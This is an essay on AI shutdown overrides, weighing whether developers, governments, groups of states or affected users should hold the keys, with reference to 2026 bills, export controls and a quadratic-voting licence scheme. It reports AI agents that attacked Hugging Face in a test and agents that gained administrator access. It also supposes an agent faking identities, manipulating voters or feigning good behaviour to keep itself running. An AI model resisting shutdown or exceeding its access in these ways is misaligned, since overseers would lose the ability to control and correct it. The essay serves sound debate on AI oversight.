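Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to build a shutdown mechanism, but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill without a vote, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

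Developers have a good claim to hold the keys. They know their systems best, see the first signs of trouble and already control the servers, so they can act faster than officials. But they also lose money whenever a model is off, which gives them a reason to keep it running. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. Senator Elizabeth Warren, discussing NVIDIA's chief executive and chip sales to China, told AP that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Developers who hold the keys have a similar conflict of interest.

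A government can weigh harm to people who aren't the company's customers, and voters and courts can hold it to account. But it may know too little or have motives of its own. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a real intrusion. He also warns that companies might meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. June's events support his worry about misuse, but they don't show that companies would do better by themselves, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one company's own test.

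Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. He argued that AI systems don't yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In July, OpenAI agents gained administrator access to the company's research computers, which makes the first part of that claim doubtful. Monitoring also requires someone with the power to act on the results.

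Developers and governments could share control of a model, so that either could stop it but both would have to agree to restart it. This would guard against a reluctant company or a deceived official, but it would also let either side keep the model off indefinitely. A court or another outside body would therefore need a way to end the deadlock.

### Several states together

Foreign buyers have reason to object if one government holds the keys. Sharma gives the example of a manufacturer that might have to switch off chips in an active defence system because of its own country's export rules. The buyer might not know that the off switch existed.

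The June order made this fear more concrete, though it concerned models, not chips. Every customer abroad lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a decision in Washington that they could not vote on or read. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they need their own models or a less restrictive supplier.

Existing disputes over chips are mostly about who may buy them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection to adding three export-control measures to the US defence bill. In November the Commerce Department said it would also restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which Chinese companies had used to get computing power (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A country that can't buy new chips can keep using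 the ones it has, but it could lose the use of those too if they depended on expiring licences controlled from abroad.

One answer is to give several states a share of the key. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor whose rules could be set by a range of parties, from the chip's owner to a *quorum* of states, meaning a set number that must agree. States could require joint approval for large new training runs. The chips would then do some of the work of a neutral inspector, which would be useful if, as Petrie and colleagues believe, a third party that all the major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find.

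But the states would still have to agree on who gets a vote. If each of five powers had to approve every run, any one of them could block its rivals' runs. If three approvals were enough, a bloc of three could approve its own runs and block those of the other two. Allies may also share intelligence, so one false report could persuade all of them, as in the example with five key holders.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting a state buy irrevocable access to another country's model. The model would run on chips in the buyer's territory, and the buyer could use it privately but not copy or change it. This would reassure a country that fears a remote shutdown. But nobody outside the country could stop that copy if it turned out to be dangerous, so the arrangement is better suited to models whose risks people already understand than to the newest ones.

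### Users and other people an agent affects

The people affected by an agent's decisions could also hold the keys. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes regular votes in which people who benefit from an agent pay to keep it running and people it harms pay to stop it. They pay in a special currency that the agent doesn't have. If enough people support the agent, the system issues a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. When the licence expires, they vote again.

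To limit the influence of wealth, Chandra and colleagues add the square roots of the contributions on each side and then square the total. In their example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 units in total but score (5 × √4)² = 100, while the objector scores (√36)² = 36. The agent can run if the supporters' score and their lead are both large enough. Starting an agent takes a bigger lead than keeping it running, so small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off.

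The formula depends on counting people correctly. If the objector split the 36 units evenly among four fake accounts, that side would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144 and win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies that each voter is a distinct human. An agent that could create convincing identities, or hire people to lend theirs, could use the same trick to keep itself running.

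The agent could also persuade the voters. Chandra and colleagues call the agent's manipulation of the electorate the central open problem. Adding voters gives little protection if the agent talks to all of them every day, and an agent could behave well until it had won their trust.

The scheme is not intended for decisions that risk catastrophic or irreversible harm. An outside body certifies a safety limit that no vote can exceed, so that body holds a veto over the users, and someone has to appoint it. The scheme suits a town's planning assistant much better than a frontier model, because the town can reverse a bad decision and its residents know what they want.

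### When an override works too well

The reliability that makes an override useful against an AI also makes it useful to someone who wants power over other people. A government that could switch off any AI system could silence a newspaper that depended on one or ruin a company that criticised it. The threat alone could be enough to deter criticism.

A company can disobey an ordinary legal order. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that thought an order was unlawful could keep its model running while it went to court, risking penalties of up to $20 million a day. Five days of refusal could cost $100 million, which the largest developers could afford. But a chip without a fresh licence stops working, so a wrongful refusal to renew takes effect before any judge hears the case. This automatic stop is valuable if the AI really is dangerous and the company is reluctant to act.

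The danger also depends on what the key allows its holder to do. Someone whose key can only stop a system can threaten to shut it down but can't direct it. A key used to sign rules gives its holder more power. In Governable AI, whoever signs the rules could use them to steer the car. Keeping these powers on separate keys with different holders would limit what any one holder could do.

Lieu answers that governments already have the power and that a statute would tie it to conditions and a right of appeal. The events of June support the first claim. The second is weaker, because the bill leaves in place the export powers that Commerce appears to have used, and an official who found the new conditions inconvenient could use those powers instead. The administration has also shown little wish for published procedures. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center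 for American Progress, 2026) notes that the administration reportedly completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but declined to make it public. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) describes broad executive discretion as this administration's usual way of governing.

A different reply is that refusing to build an override leaves power with the company that runs the system, or with the system itself if the company loses control, rather than spreading it out. That is a strong argument for having some override, but it helps much less in deciding who should hold it, or whether it should cover every chip in a country when covering the largest data centres would be enough.

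The power could also be divided over time. One official might be able to stop a system for three days, after which the stop would lapse unless a judge signed an extension. An emergency order would take effect immediately, but no single official could keep a system off for nineteen days, as happened in June to most users of the two Claude models. The judge would need access to evidence that neither the official nor the AI had selected, and would have to be free to refuse. A government that could replace judges at will could obtain a validly signed extension by appointing one who would agree to it.
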